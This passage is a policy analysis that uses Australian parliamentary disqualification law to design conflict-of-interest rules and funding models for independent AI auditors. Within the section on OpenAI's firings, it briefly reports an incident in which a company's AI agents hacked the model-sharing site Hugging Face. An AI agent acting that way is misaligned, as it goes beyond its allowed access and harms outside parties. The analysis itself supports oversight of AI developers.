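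Repaying evaluators' expenses is different from paying them. Mark Hewitson, another member of the Commons, kept his seat because the boards he served on repaid only what he had spent on travel and lost in earnings. An evaluator gains nothing when the developer refunds a train fare. But a generous daily allowance is pay, because the evaluator keeps it whatever the trip cost.

Profit can take forms other than money. Lord Palmerston, while prime minister, accepted the honorary post of Lord Warden of the Cinque Ports in 1861. The post had no salary, but it came with various fees, a right to shipwrecks and the use of Walmer Castle, so Palmerston had to win his seat again. Computing credits from an AI developer are just as clearly a benefit if evaluators can spend them on their own projects.

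The profit does not have to come from the government either. Twomey describes the case of Sir Roland Jennings, a member of the Commons whom the Treasury had appointed as a "public auditor" so that he could audit the accounts of his local British Legion and a village club. The Treasury paid him nothing, and he charged the Legion one guinea a year. The committee found that he held an office of profit under the Crown, regardless of who paid the guinea. Twomey adds that routing the money through a company makes no difference.

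Ignoring who pays is sensible when the developer chose the person for the post. If a developer picks one of its researchers for a fellowship that a foundation funds, the researcher still owes the position to the developer. But if the foundation chose the researcher without the developer's help, the foundation's payments should not count as the developer's.

If, as in Jennings's case, appointment is enough and the source of the money is irrelevant, then every auditor a developer chooses holds a paid post from that developer. Copying the Australian rule literally would make the auditee-pays model impossible. A clause about individuals' other ties should therefore exempt the evaluation contract, which needs its own rules.

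### Holds: when a promised job counts

Section 44(iv) applies to someone who "holds" an office, and lawyers have never settled whether that includes a person who has accepted a job but not started it. Vince Gair, a senator from Queensland, accepted the post of ambassador to Ireland in March 1974 and kept voting in the Senate until the news came out on 2 April. The Solicitor-General advised that Gair had held the post since he accepted it. Several legal scholars thought he could not hold it while the existing ambassador was still in Dublin. A general election made the question moot before any court could decide it.

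An older case from New South Wales is a better guide to the danger. In 1859 a committee investigated whether the government had won the vote of Robert Owen, a member of the colonial legislature, by offering him a judgeship. It found no formal offer, but condemned the government for holding out the prospect of the job. The committee thought this more dangerous than appointing him, because the premier could still withdraw that prospect if Owen voted against the government.

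That applies to an evaluator who has accepted a job at a developer and is due to start next month. The company can still delay or cancel the job, so the evaluator has a strong incentive not to give it a reason to. A bar should cover accepted jobs and rights to return to old ones, but it cannot cover every hope of a job, because most capable evaluators could imagine working for a developer one day.

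### Affiliates, investors and rivals

The High Court counted Cleary's state post because section 44(iv) covers "any office of profit under the Crown" and because of the risk of conflicting duties. Neither reason helps much in deciding which companies count as the developer. No constitutional text requires "developer" to include its investors, and a bar meant to prevent financial dependence doesn't rely on the argument about conflicting duties.

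Legislatures that were free to choose have differed on whether posts under other governments should disqualify a member. As Twomey notes, India's rule covers posts under state governments, while Canada's is limited to federal ones. New South Wales changed its rule in 1980 to exempt most posts under other governments, on the ground that another government's influence over a state member would be ineffective. This approach suggests a test for employers other than the developer. Their staff should be barred from evaluating the developer if the employer controls their pay and has a strong reason to want a lenient report.

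Affiliates easily meet this test. A parent company profits when its AI subsidiary does well, and it can move staff and money between the two. If affiliates did not count, a developer could make an engineer eligible by transferring them to a sister company for the length of the audit. The bar would also cover people in the group who have nothing to do with AI, much as section 44(iv) covers teachers, but few of them would be useful evaluators.

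Large investors usually meet the definition as well. Amazon holds 5% of OpenAI after investing $50 billion, and had previously invested in Anthropic, according to a headline on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn that accompanies 李's *IPO前再套现*. An Amazon security researcher who helped to evaluate OpenAI could find a fault that reduced the value of Amazon's stake by billions of dollars. The case for excluding that researcher is stronger than the case for excluding Cleary was, because the federal government had no power over his Victorian teaching job.

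It is hard to decide how small a shareholding should count. Small shareholders have little at stake, and someone would have to research the ownership of every evaluator's employer. A 5% threshold would cover Amazon and exclude most small holdings. But the figure is arbitrary, and 5% of a small start-up may be worth less than 0.1% of OpenAI, so a rule-maker might reasonably prefer a threshold in dollars.

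A rival's employees do not depend on the developer, and the bar would be much harder to justify if it also covered hostility to the developer. Recusal is a better way to handle these employees, unless a shared owner brings them within the rule for affiliates and investors.

### A model clause

The wording below is original to this reference, and no court or legislature has adopted it.

A person may not help carry out an evaluation of a developer while that person (a) holds a paid post at the developer, or a paid post elsewhere that the developer filled or effectively controls; (b) has accepted such a post, or has a right to return to one; (c) does other paid work for the developer, or is waiting for payment for it; or (d) owns shares or similar rights that the developer can, at its discretion, cancel or stop that person from selling. A post is paid if pay attaches to it, even if the person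 is on leave or declines the money, and whoever provides the money. Pay includes benefits in kind for the person's own use, but not repayment of actual expenses, or access and computing that the person uses only for the evaluation. "Developer" includes any company that controls the developer, is under its control or has the same parent, and any company that owns at least 5% of it. The contract for the evaluation itself is not a post or paid work under this rule, and answering the evaluators' questions is not helping to carry out the evaluation.

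The clause applies to individuals. It does not cover an audit firm that earns much of its income from one developer, and it sets no waiting period after a tie ends.

The definition also depends on facts that an evaluator can check before starting work. Its vaguest phrase is "effectively controls", which *Re Lambie* helps to narrow. A developer effectively controls a post if it has power over whether the person keeps the post or its pay. A developer that only gives an outside body technical instructions does not control the posts there.

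### Applying the clause to six people

#### An employee on unpaid leave

The clause excludes the employee for the same reasons that *Sykes v Cleary* excluded a teacher on leave. The employee still holds the post, and the post carries pay.

Recent firings at OpenAI illustrate how much power an employer keeps over such a person. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company fired three safety researchers around the start of October 2026, accusing them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. One of them says he had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation of an incident in which the company's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The three say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, according to *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*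 (Huo, 2026). OpenAI disputes this and says it fired them for mishandling sensitive information.

It is hard to judge who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, which works on AI law and policy, said on X that existing law protects whistleblowers in California when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside the company. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations. If he is right, an employee on leave who joined a private evaluation and reported too much could lose their job and have little legal protection.

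#### A former employee with vested shares

Vested shares are shares that an employee has fully earned and would normally keep after leaving. Section 44(iv) contains no real equivalent to them, because members of Parliament cannot own shares in the government. Vested shares can still leave a person dependent on the developer, as OpenAI's exit agreements showed.

On 17 May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's agreement for departing staff forbade them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives or from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or broke it, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars, according to the passage that Willison (2024) quotes.

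Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Days later, Vox obtained documents suggesting that he had known. They showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the equity terms, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*.

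On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former staff that it had not cancelled, and would not cancel, any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also promised to remove the language from its exit papers and released former staff from the ban on criticism, unless the ban was mutual.

The original terms are a very clear example of effective control. The people they covered had no post at OpenAI and drew no salary from it, but the company could take away possibly most of their wealth if they criticised it, and an unfavourable evaluation is a form of criticism. Altman's assurance that OpenAI had never used this power does little to resolve the problem, because a threat can work without being carried out.

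The 2024 promise removed most of this problem, but perhaps not all. Legislation limited the powers over Martin and courts could review them, whereas OpenAI's former staff rely on the company's promise and whatever legal force it has. Shares are also worth little to someone who cannot sell them, and Vox reported that OpenAI had told one former employee it could prevent him from selling, according to Pixel Envy.

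Selling OpenAI shares has since become easier. In August 2026 the company reportedly bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former employees, at a price that valued it at $852 billion. For earlier sales, it had brought in outside investors as buyers. Such company-run offers are the main way for staff to sell shares before a stock market listing, though some sell privately, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June but has not announced a date, 李 reports. Once the shares trade publicly, the company should have much less control over who can sell.

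Whether the clause excludes a former employee therefore depends on the terms of the shares. Paragraph 1(d) applies if the developer may leave a particular person out of a sale, because it can then punish that person for a critical report, but not if every holder can sell on the same terms. The evaluator would need to see the share agreement to find out, and might reasonably ask the developer to give up in writing any power to exclude particular holders.

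An ordinary holding, over which the developer has no such power, still calls for automatic recusal until the person sells.

#### A one-off consultant

Suppose a security specialist spends two weeks advising a developer for a fee. Section 44(iv) would not cover this work because the specialist holds no office. The conflict clause bars the specialist from auditing the developer during those two weeks and afterwards until the developer has paid the bill, even if the specialist bills through a personal company.

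Once a contract ends, the specialist is free to evaluate the developer, subject to disclosure and any cooling-off period. This may be too lenient towards someone who takes a small job from the same developer every few months and hopes for the next one. Such a person can depend on the developer as much as an employee does, but is free to evaluate it between contracts. A cooling-off period would deal with this more reliably than trying to define "regular".

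#### A professor whose laboratory receives free computing credits

This is the hardest of the six cases. The credits have value, and the developer can stop giving them, but they go to the laboratory, while the university pays the professor's salary. Australian law treats universities as separate from the government unless the government controls them closely enough. Twomey therefore thinks university staff are unlikely to hold offices under the Crown, even though governments help fund universities.

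If the laboratory uses the credits only to test the developer's model, they are like Hewitson's travel costs, and paragraph 3 excludes them. It would also exclude METR's free tokens, as long as METR uses them only for evaluations. If the laboratory can spend the credits on any research, they are a gift to the laboratory, but still not pay for the professor's own use. The clause would let the professor take part.

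That result is somewhat unsatisfactory, because a professor whose whole research programme depends on one company's credits has more to lose than a consultant waiting for a $500 invoice, yet the clause excludes only the consultant. A rule excluding anyone whose laboratory gets more than a certain share of its budget from the developer would be hard to apply consistently, since laboratories account for donated computing in different ways, and it could exclude many academics who know the models well and use free credits. Requiring academics to disclose how much support they receive, and to recuse themselves if their laboratory could not easily manage without it, seems a better compromise. If a developer's grant pays the professor's own salary, however, the professor is in effect doing paid work for the developer, so paragraph 1(c) should apply, and a regulator could say so expressly.

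#### An employee of a rival developer

The clause does not exclude someone who works for a competitor, unless the competitor is an affiliate of the developer or owns at least 5% of it. Few developers would give an unreleased model to a rival's engineer, so the developer is likely to object before any conflict rule applies.

The rule-maker should still take the conflict seriously, because a rival's employee could be too harsh, or too lenient if the two companies expected to evaluate each other and neither wanted to provoke the other. An evaluation body should normally have such a person step aside, but without an absolute bar it could keep them for a narrow question that nobody else can answer, with a colleague checking the work.

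#### An official on secondment from the developer

A developer might lend an engineer for a year to a government institute that needs technical staff quickly. The engineer would have a government title and pass, and might take instructions only from the institute. The clause still excludes the engineer from evaluating that developer, because the engineer holds a post with it or has a right to return to one.

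An engineer on secondment from a developer is barred from evaluating their employer even if the institute pays their salary for the year, because their longer-term income still depends on the developer. The committee in Jennings's case likewise ignored where the auditor's guinea came from. The engineer could still evaluate other developers' models, where they would count as a rival's employee, or explain to colleagues how their employer's systems work.

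### Where the comparison with Parliament fails

Disqualifying a candidate limits the voters' choice. Partly for that reason, the High Court of Australia in *Re Lambie* gave the disqualification section the "greatest certainty of operation that is consistent with its language and purpose". This favoured a narrow test over one that weighed every connection between a mayor and the government.

Nobody has a claim to be an auditor comparable to an elected candidate's claim to sit in parliament. Barring an engineer from evaluating a particular developer takes away some of the engineer's work, but it doesn't deprive voters of the representative they chose. A rule-maker can therefore extend the bar to consultants and investors' employees, and give a regulator some discretion, more freely than a court could when interpreting section 44(iv).

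Certainty still has practical value. An engineer needs to know whether to resign before accepting an evaluation, and a developer that dislikes a critical report might use a vague tie to discredit it. Under Britain's old general phrase, members of the Commons kept losing their seats over minor posts, including one on the Commonwealth Dried Fruits Control Board, and Parliament had to pass special Acts to rescue most of them. In 1957 it replaced the phrase with descriptions and lists of disqualifying posts that ministers could update by order, as Twomey recounts. A regulator could similarly publish examples under the clause and revise them as developers invent new ways to pay people.

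The comparison also fails for evaluators who are hostile to the developer. Parliament is supposed to include the government's opponents, and section 44(iv) does not exclude them. But an evaluator who wants the developer to fail is no more impartial than one who wants it to succeed. A bar on paid ties protects only against bias in the developer's favour, so it cannot be a complete test of whether someone should judge the developer's work.

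## Dealing with the audit fee itself

The model clause bans paid work for the developer but exempts the evaluation contract itself, which leaves a large gap. An evaluator that gets much of its income from one developer has almost as much reason to please it as an employee, even if nobody at the evaluator has ever been employed there.

A similar problem arises in the Australian Parliament, because a government can win over a member with a profitable contract as easily as with a job. The Constitution therefore has a separate rule for contracts, which the High Court has interpreted in two very different ways.

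### Section 44(v) and the twenty-five members

Section 44(v) disqualifies anyone with a "direct or indirect pecuniary interest" in an agreement with the federal public service. The rule descends from a British Act of 1782 that barred government contractors from the House of Commons. That Act applied to people who held or enjoyed a contract, and the constitutional conventions of the 1890s changed the wording to cover people with a financial interest in one, even an indirect interest. Colonial laws already used similar language to stop local councillors from voting on matters in which they had money at stake.

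Section 44(v) makes one exception. An interest does not count if the person has it only as a shareholder in an incorporated company, in common with the other shareholders, and the company has more than twenty-five of them. The delegates worried that politicians would use small companies as cover. According to Roos and Saunders (2017), in *Re Robert John Day AO*, Edmund Barton, who led the convention, warned that exempting every company would allow "a fraud upon the public". Twenty-five was then the most shareholders a proprietary company could have in Victoria, so the number roughly separated family businesses from companies with many outside owners.

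### From Re Webster to Re Day

In *Re Webster* (1975), Chief Justice Barwick, sitting alone, held that Senator Webster could keep his seat, although Webster seemed to be the kind of person the delegates had in mind. AUSPUBLAW's *Another Day in Court* (2016) describes him as a shareholder, managing director, secretary and manager of a family company that supplied timber and hardware to the government. The company had only nine shareholders.

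Barwick thought section 44(v), like the 1782 Act, was meant to protect Parliament from the influence of the Crown. Roos and Saunders list the four conditions he derived from this. The contractor must still have work to do under the contract. The government must be able to use the contract to influence the contractor in parliamentary affairs. The prospect of financial gain must expose the member to that influence, and the interest must be in that particular agreement. Barwick held that orders placed from time to time were not an agreement of the relevant kind, and that owning shares in a company did not by itself give the shareholder an interest in its contracts. His judgment made section 44(v) a "dead letter" for four decades, according to Inside Story.

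The rule revived because of a lease on an office in Adelaide. Bob Day, a senator for South Australia, wanted to work from a building that his family's company owned, but officials told him the government could not rent from a sitting senator. The family company then sold the building for $2.1 million to a new company controlled by a business associate, and lent the new company the full price. The new company leased part of the building to the government for $66,540 a year. It planned to repay the family company from the rent, and the family company would then repay a bank loan that Day had guaranteed. In February 2016 the new company asked the government to send the rent to a bank account that turned out to be Day's own. Officials became suspicious and never paid the rent.

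In the High Court of Australia's *Re Day [No 2]* (2017), all seven judges held that section 44(v) disqualified Day and rejected Barwick's reading. They held that the rule also exists to stop members from taking positions in which their own finances may conflict with their duty to the public. So it made no difference whether the government could have used the lease to influence Day, or that he had no legal right to the rent.

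The judges said that section 44(v) does not cover the ordinary agreements that a government makes with citizens. A merchant does not gain an interest in a government contractor's agreement by selling the contractor timber, and a member whose wife works in the public service has no interest in her employment contract just because her salary helps to pay their mortgage. Justice Gageler adopted an older test, under which a person has an indirect interest if they expect a benefit that depends on the contract being performed. The connection must be immediate, not "a mediate chain of possibilities".

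Blackshield (2017), in *Close of Day*, doubts that this test is clear. Three of the judges would have disqualified Day even without the direction to pay the rent into his own account, because the rent would eventually have reduced his bank debt. The rent would have had to pass through two companies first, which looks rather like a chain of possibilities. The best answer is probably that Day had arranged the chain himself so that the rent would reach him, which Gageler treated as strong evidence that it would.

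### What each reading would mean for an audit firm

Suppose an evaluator has 20 staff and an income of $4 million a year. Developer A pays it $1.4 million, or 35% of that income. Three other developers pay $1.8 million between them, and a foundation gives $800,000. The evaluator is invented, but its size is realistic. Brundage and colleagues put Apollo Research's staff at about 15 to 20, and The Decoder reports that AVERI, which campaigns for AI auditing, has raised $7.5 million.

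Barwick's approach would cover very little. A three-year audit contract with work still to do might count, because Developer A could use it to influence the evaluator. But if Developer A ordered one evaluation at a time, the orders would resemble Webster's timber sales and probably escape the rule. This is the wrong result for auditing, because an evaluator that never knows whether it will get another order has more reason to be lenient than one with three years of guaranteed work. Barwick's approach would also clear the evaluator's shareholders and most of its staff.

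*Re Day* would catch far more. The evaluator has a direct interest in its own contract, and its owners have an indirect one unless the exception for larger companies applies. Basing that exception on the number of owners makes some sense. If a tenth of Developer A's fee is profit and three founders own the evaluator equally, each gains about $47,000 from the contract. With 30 equal shareholders, each gains less than $5,000. But the number is a crude measure, because someone who owned 90% of a company with 26 shareholders would still be exempt.

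The exception does not cover employees as such. A manager whose bonus depends on renewing Developer A's contract would have an interest in it under *Re Day*, but an analyst on a fixed salary probably would not. Even so, if staff numbers fall in proportion to income, losing Developer A would eliminate seven of the 20 jobs. The analysts presumably know this, so a rule covering only owners and bonuses would miss much of the pressure on them.

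The judges' exclusion of ordinary dealings is easier to apply to AI audits. An evaluator that pays the published price for access to a developer's models is in the same position as any other customer, so the rules need not treat that purchase as a conflict.

Applied in full, *Re Day* would disqualify every auditor that a developer pays. Parliament can exclude contractors because other people can stand for election, but a private audit is itself a contract, so the auditor will always have a financial interest in it. It is more useful to ask who can take the money away, a question drawn from the effective control test in *Re Lambie*.

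### When the developer chooses and pays

Under the auditee-pays model, Developer A chooses the evaluator and can end the relationship by cancelling the contract or declining to renew it. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* points out that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers under the FRONTIER Act too. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers and the Trump administration have endorsed this kind of self-regulation in a voluntary accord.

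Brundage and colleagues warn in an appendix on payment that auditors who compete for such contracts may start "rubber stamping" their clients' claims. Kalkar and colleagues describe this happening in credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that could not get the top rating for its securities from one agency went to another. Even an honest agency could feel pressure to be lenient when it saw which competitors were getting the business.

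Contract terms can reduce this pressure. Developer A could commit to three years, with no right to cancel because of an unwelcome finding, and deposit each year's fee with a third party before that year's work begins. That would protect $4.2 million of the evaluator's income but nothing from the fourth year on, so the evaluator might become more cautious about reporting unwelcome findings as renewal approached.

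Compulsory rotation would remove an evaluator's hope of renewal. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) recommends it for assessors who work with a single developer, and compares it with the rules for companies listed in the United Kingdom. But an evaluator in its last year might seek other work from Developer A, such as consulting, so rotation needs a ban on selling other services to the same client. Rotation also needs enough evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialised organisations in this field employ only a few hundred people in total.

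### A cap on income from one client

A rule could instead limit how much of an evaluator's income comes from any one developer. Developer A would still choose the evaluator and could still drop it, but the evaluator would then lose a smaller share of its income.

Suppose the cap is 15%. If the evaluator's other income stays at $2.6 million, it can accept at most about $459,000 from Developer A, which is 15% of the new $3.06 million total. That is a third of the present fee and may not pay for a serious audit. To keep the whole $1.4 million, the evaluator would need a total income of $9.3 million, so it would have to triple what it earns from everyone else.

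The small number of possible clients makes this harder still. An evaluator whose only income is developers' fees needs at least seven clients to keep each one below 15% of its income, because six clients at 15% each would supply only 90%. METR's joint exercise in early 2026 involved only four developers. An evaluator that audited all four for equal fees, with no other income, would get 25% of its income from each. It could comply only by raising at least 40% of its income from donors or other work.

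A low cap would therefore favour large companies with other lines of business. Anthropic announced a partnership with the consultancy Accenture on evaluation in September 2026, and $1.4 million would be a tiny share of Accenture's revenue. But a small share does not make the auditors independent, because the managers who look after a client may owe their bonuses and promotions to it. Koivula and Tlaie cite Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing it. Andersen was one of the world's largest accounting firms, so a cap on each client's share of its total income would almost certainly not have helped. For large firms, a cap would have to apply to the team or office that does the work.

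A rule-maker could also tie the cap to the number of developers needing audits, for example by setting it at one and a half times an equal share. With four developers, the cap would be 37.5%, and the hypothetical evaluator would barely comply. With ten, it would fall to 15%. New evaluators would need a grace period, because a new firm's first client supplies all of its fees.

### A levy paid into a common fund

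Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund. In July 2025 they estimated this at roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. Even the lower amount would pay for seven audits the size of Developer A's. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would select and pay the assessors, so Developer A could not choose its assessor or end the contract.

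If the fund paid for the audits of all four developers in the example, it would supply $3.2 million, or 80% of the evaluator's income. If Developer A contributes 40% of the fund's money, $1.28 million of the evaluator's income still comes from Developer A, which is 32% of the total and hardly less than before. Under a rule that only traced the source of the money, this would count as almost no improvement. But Developer A can no longer withhold its money from this evaluator in particular, and its power to do so was the main problem with the fee.

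This works only if Developer A has to contribute. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are developers, could bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. A developer that disliked the fund's choices could then threaten to leave. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar weakness in the Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what Meta removes from its platforms. Meta first put $130 million into a trust to cover six years. It cannot take that money back, but the Board relies on Meta for more when the trust runs low.

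Kalkar and colleagues therefore want legislation to make developers pay in advance. Their main precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies and collects compulsory fees from those companies. The Board shows that a compulsory levy is practical, but it is much weaker evidence that a fund can choose auditors well, because the fees pay for the supervisor and the companies still hire their own auditors.

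The new danger is that the evaluator becomes dependent on the fund. An administrator who wants to avoid trouble could favour evaluators who finish on time and upset nobody. Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators bid under published rules, and would compare prices only among those that are technically good enough. The fund would pay as evaluators completed agreed stages, and would pay no more for finding more failures. It would also keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the developers nor the original evaluator could veto. The reserve is perhaps the most valuable idea, because a careless or timid evaluator would know that someone else might redo the work.

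The levy also has to charge the right companies. A developer that rents its computing power might report little capital spending, even if its models are as dangerous as those of a company that builds its own data centres. Charging by the cost and complexity of the evaluation, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, would be fairer but would leave more room for dispute. Competition law may also be an obstacle when rival companies pool their money, though Koivula and Tlaie think independent administration would help.

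### Assignment by a regulator

A regulator can choose the auditor without setting up a fund. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can require a financial firm to be reviewed by an outside "skilled person". Kalkar and colleagues explain that either the regulator or the firm appoints the reviewer, and the firm pays in both cases. Only appointment by the regulator would solve the problem discussed here.

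Under that version, Developer A still pays $1.4 million, which is 35% of the evaluator's income, but it cannot replace the evaluator with a more agreeable one. The only pressure it can still apply is to pay late or dispute the bill, and advance payment to the regulator would prevent that. If the regulator assigns the audits of all four developers, it controls 80% of the evaluator's income, just as the fund would.

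An evaluator chosen by the regulator has a reason to please it. A regulator that has already allowed a model onto the market may not want to hear that the model is dangerous, while one that the press has just criticised may prefer auditors who find plenty of faults. Choosing at random from a list of qualified evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment, would prevent favouritism, but it works badly for a specialised test that only two or three organisations can run.

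Stein and colleagues think publicly appointed auditors may be more independent than those chosen by the company being audited. But they also say that many of these auditors currently have conflicts of interest, for instance because they also do consulting, and that public tendering is inflexible. Banning an assigned evaluator from selling anything else to the developer would be an easy remedy for the conflicts.

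### Public evaluators

Governments could do the audits themselves. A public institute would assign its own staff, and Developer A would have no contract to end. All of the institute's income would come from the government, unless the government charged the developer a fee.

Stein and colleagues want public bodies to help run safety-critical evaluations, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. They would leave security audits, governance audits and tests that need only the model's answers mostly to private firms under public oversight. This division makes sense because the most sensitive access is what a developer is most likely to use as leverage.

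Public auditing would be expensive. Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees, as in nuclear safety. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while its American counterpart has substantially fewer resources, according to Brundage and colleagues. Public bodies may also struggle to match developers' salaries. If a public institute took over all four audits in the example, the private evaluator would be left with its $800,000 grant and would have to dismiss most of its staff. Some might join the institute, but others might well go to the developers.

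The new conflict comes from political pressure. A minister who wants AI investment, or whose department has just bought the model, may not welcome a bad result and can cut the institute's budget. A fixed budget for several years and a legal duty to publish results would help, but neither would stop a government determined to weaken the institute.

### Insurers who bear the loss

The remaining model gives the choice of auditor to someone who loses money if the audit is wrong. AI Frontiers argues for compulsory liability insurance, which would make insurers stake their own capital on their risk assessments. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has good reason to hire a demanding evaluator. An analysis from the Institute for Law & AI adds that insurers want to lower risk so they can win customers with cheaper premiums, and that they profit directly from any reduction in risk after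 selling a policy. Brundage and colleagues also find this model attractive and call insurers "natural principals" for auditing.

The insurer would choose the evaluator and could dismiss it. But unless the law prevented it, Developer A would choose the insurer. If Developer A moved to an insurer that used a different evaluator, the first evaluator would lose the same $1.4 million as if Developer A had dismissed it. So the evaluator could still depend on Developer A for 35% of its income, though less visibly. If one insurer covered all four developers, that insurer would also control 80% of the evaluator's income.

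*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that insurance against cyberattacks did little to make companies more secure. Many insurers relied on questionnaires instead of more accurate checks because they feared losing customers to less intrusive competitors. They also lacked good data on past attacks and on which precautions worked. Both problems are likely to be worse for AI, where the most serious kinds of accident have no precedent.

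Insurers also care only about losses they have to pay. If a policy covers at most $500 million, a $10 billion disaster costs the insurer no more than a $500 million one, so it has little reason to pay for tests aimed at the larger disaster. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests increasing cover with catastrophe bonds, which regulators could make compulsory. Investors would put up money in advance and receive regular payments from the developer, but could lose their money if a defined catastrophe occurred. This would bring in more capital, but cover would still be limited. Investors would also care whether an event met the bond's definition of a catastrophe, which is not quite the same as whether the model was safe.

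Many insurers do not want the business yet. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI systems, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* mainly blames a lack of information, because insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Auditors could supply that information. Insurers may therefore need a working audit system before they can offer much cover, so a rule-maker can't count on them to create one.

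### Combining the models

The table shows how much of the hypothetical evaluator's income Developer A could take away under each model, assuming that the levy, assignment and insurance models would each apply to all four developers.

| Model | Who chooses the auditor | Who can end the contract | Income Developer A could take away | Largest share under another body's control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
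| Developer pays, with a fixed three-year term | Developer A | Developer A, at renewal | 35%, but only after the term | None above 35%, unless one of the other three developers pays nearly all of their $1.8 million |
| Developer pays, with a 15% cap | Developer A | Developer A | 15% | 15% for any other developer |
| Compulsory levy | The fund | The fund | None | 80%, the fund |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | The regulator | None, if it pays in advance | 80%, the regulator |
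| Public evaluator | The government | The government | None | All of the institute's income, the government |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The insurer, or Developer A by changing insurer | Up to 35%, indirectly | Up to 80%, if one insurer covers all four |

Every funding model leaves the evaluator dependent on somebody, but depending on a fund or a regulator is better than depending on the developer being audited. Brundage and colleagues reasonably decline to recommend a particular model because there is so little evidence comparing them, but a rule-maker who has made audits compulsory has to choose one. The strongest option is a compulsory levy, with the fund or a regulator assigning the evaluators and a public institute running the most sensitive tests. Insurers could also commission their own checks.

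Developers will keep paying their auditors until a fund is set up, which will take time. In the meantime, the rule should require fixed terms and advance payment, ban the sale of other services to the same developer, and make evaluators publish the share of their income from each client. A cap on that share should start high and fall as the number of clients grows. If a 15% cap applied today, the hypothetical evaluator would have to give up two-thirds of its largest audit, and Developer A might hire a consulting company that hopes to sell it something else.

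## Setting when the bar begins and ends, and whom it excuses

The model clause bars people from an evaluation only while they have a paid tie to the developer. An engineer could therefore resign from the developer on Monday and join the audit on Tuesday, or an evaluator could finish a favourable report on Friday and start a job with the developer the following week. To prevent both, a rule-maker has to extend the bar to cover paid ties before and after the audit. But a longer bar excludes more people, and there are few qualified evaluators.

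### An election that had not finished

*Sykes v Cleary* established that the process of "being chosen" for Parliament includes nomination, but left open when the process ends. The question came up again after Hollie Hughes stood for the Senate in New South Wales in 2016. Electoral officials received her nomination on 3 June, people voted on 2 July, and officials declared the winners, who did not include Hughes, on 4 August. On 1 July 2017 she began a seven-year, part-time appointment to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed government decisions.

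On 27 October 2017 the High Court held that Fiona Nash, one of the winners, had been ineligible under the rule on foreign citizenship, and that a special count of the ballots should fill her seat. About 45 minutes later, Hughes emailed her resignation from the tribunal. Hughes was then next in line for Nash's seat in the special count.

In the High Court of Australia's *Re Nash [No 2]* (2017), all five judges held that Hughes could not take the seat. The federal Attorney-General had argued, with her support, that the process of being chosen ends on polling day. The judges said it continues until officials have counted the votes and declared a result, and that declaring a disqualified person elected does not complete it. Nash had never validly won, so the 2016 election was still incomplete in 2017, and Hughes had held a government post for almost four months of that time.

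The judges recognised that this might seem "harsh or unduly technical", but answered that Hughes had chosen to take the job when a challenge to one of the winners was always possible. That is a demanding standard, because a losing candidate can hardly turn down every government job for years in case a winner proves ineligible. The Senate referred Nash's case to the court some 13 months after her election. Barristers assisting the court gave a better justification in submissions to the High Court of Australia (2017), objecting that someone could otherwise hold a government post and then enter the Parliament to which they had been accountable in that post.

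Section 45 vacates a member's seat as soon as they take a disqualifying post. The two sections leave no gap, as the High Court of Australia explained again in *Re Lambie*. Candidates must hold no such post from nomination until there is a valid result, and members must hold none after that.

### Proposal, fieldwork and publication

An audit has roughly the same stages as an election. The proposal names the team and the tests, as a nomination names a candidate. Fieldwork, when the evaluators run the tests and interview staff, corresponds to polling, and publishing the report corresponds to declaring the result.

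The case for starting the bar at the first stage is stronger for an audit than it was in *Sykes v Cleary*, because the proposal determines what the evaluators will examine. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) gives the example of an evaluator who agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report that customers mistake for a broader endorsement. Anyone who helps write the proposal should therefore have no ties to the developer at that point.

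An engineer who has no part in the proposal can leave the developer later, as long as the tie ends and any cooling-off period passes before the engineer first works on the audit. This avoids most of the burden that troubled Justice Deane in *Sykes v Cleary*.

The bar should last until publication because evaluators still have to interpret the results and agree on redactions after the fieldwork ends. The bill text in *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026) would give a developer 30 days after receiving the yearly audit report to publish a redacted copy. If the bar ended on delivery, evaluators could discuss jobs with the developer while they were discussing redactions. Ending it at publication gives the developer some control over the date, but this seems harmless because publishing late would only prolong the ban on evaluators working for that developer.

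The table sets out what should happen if someone ends a tie, or accepts a job, at each stage.

| Stage | Someone ends a tie to the developer | Someone accepts a job with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the proposal | May join the team after any cooling-off period | May not join |
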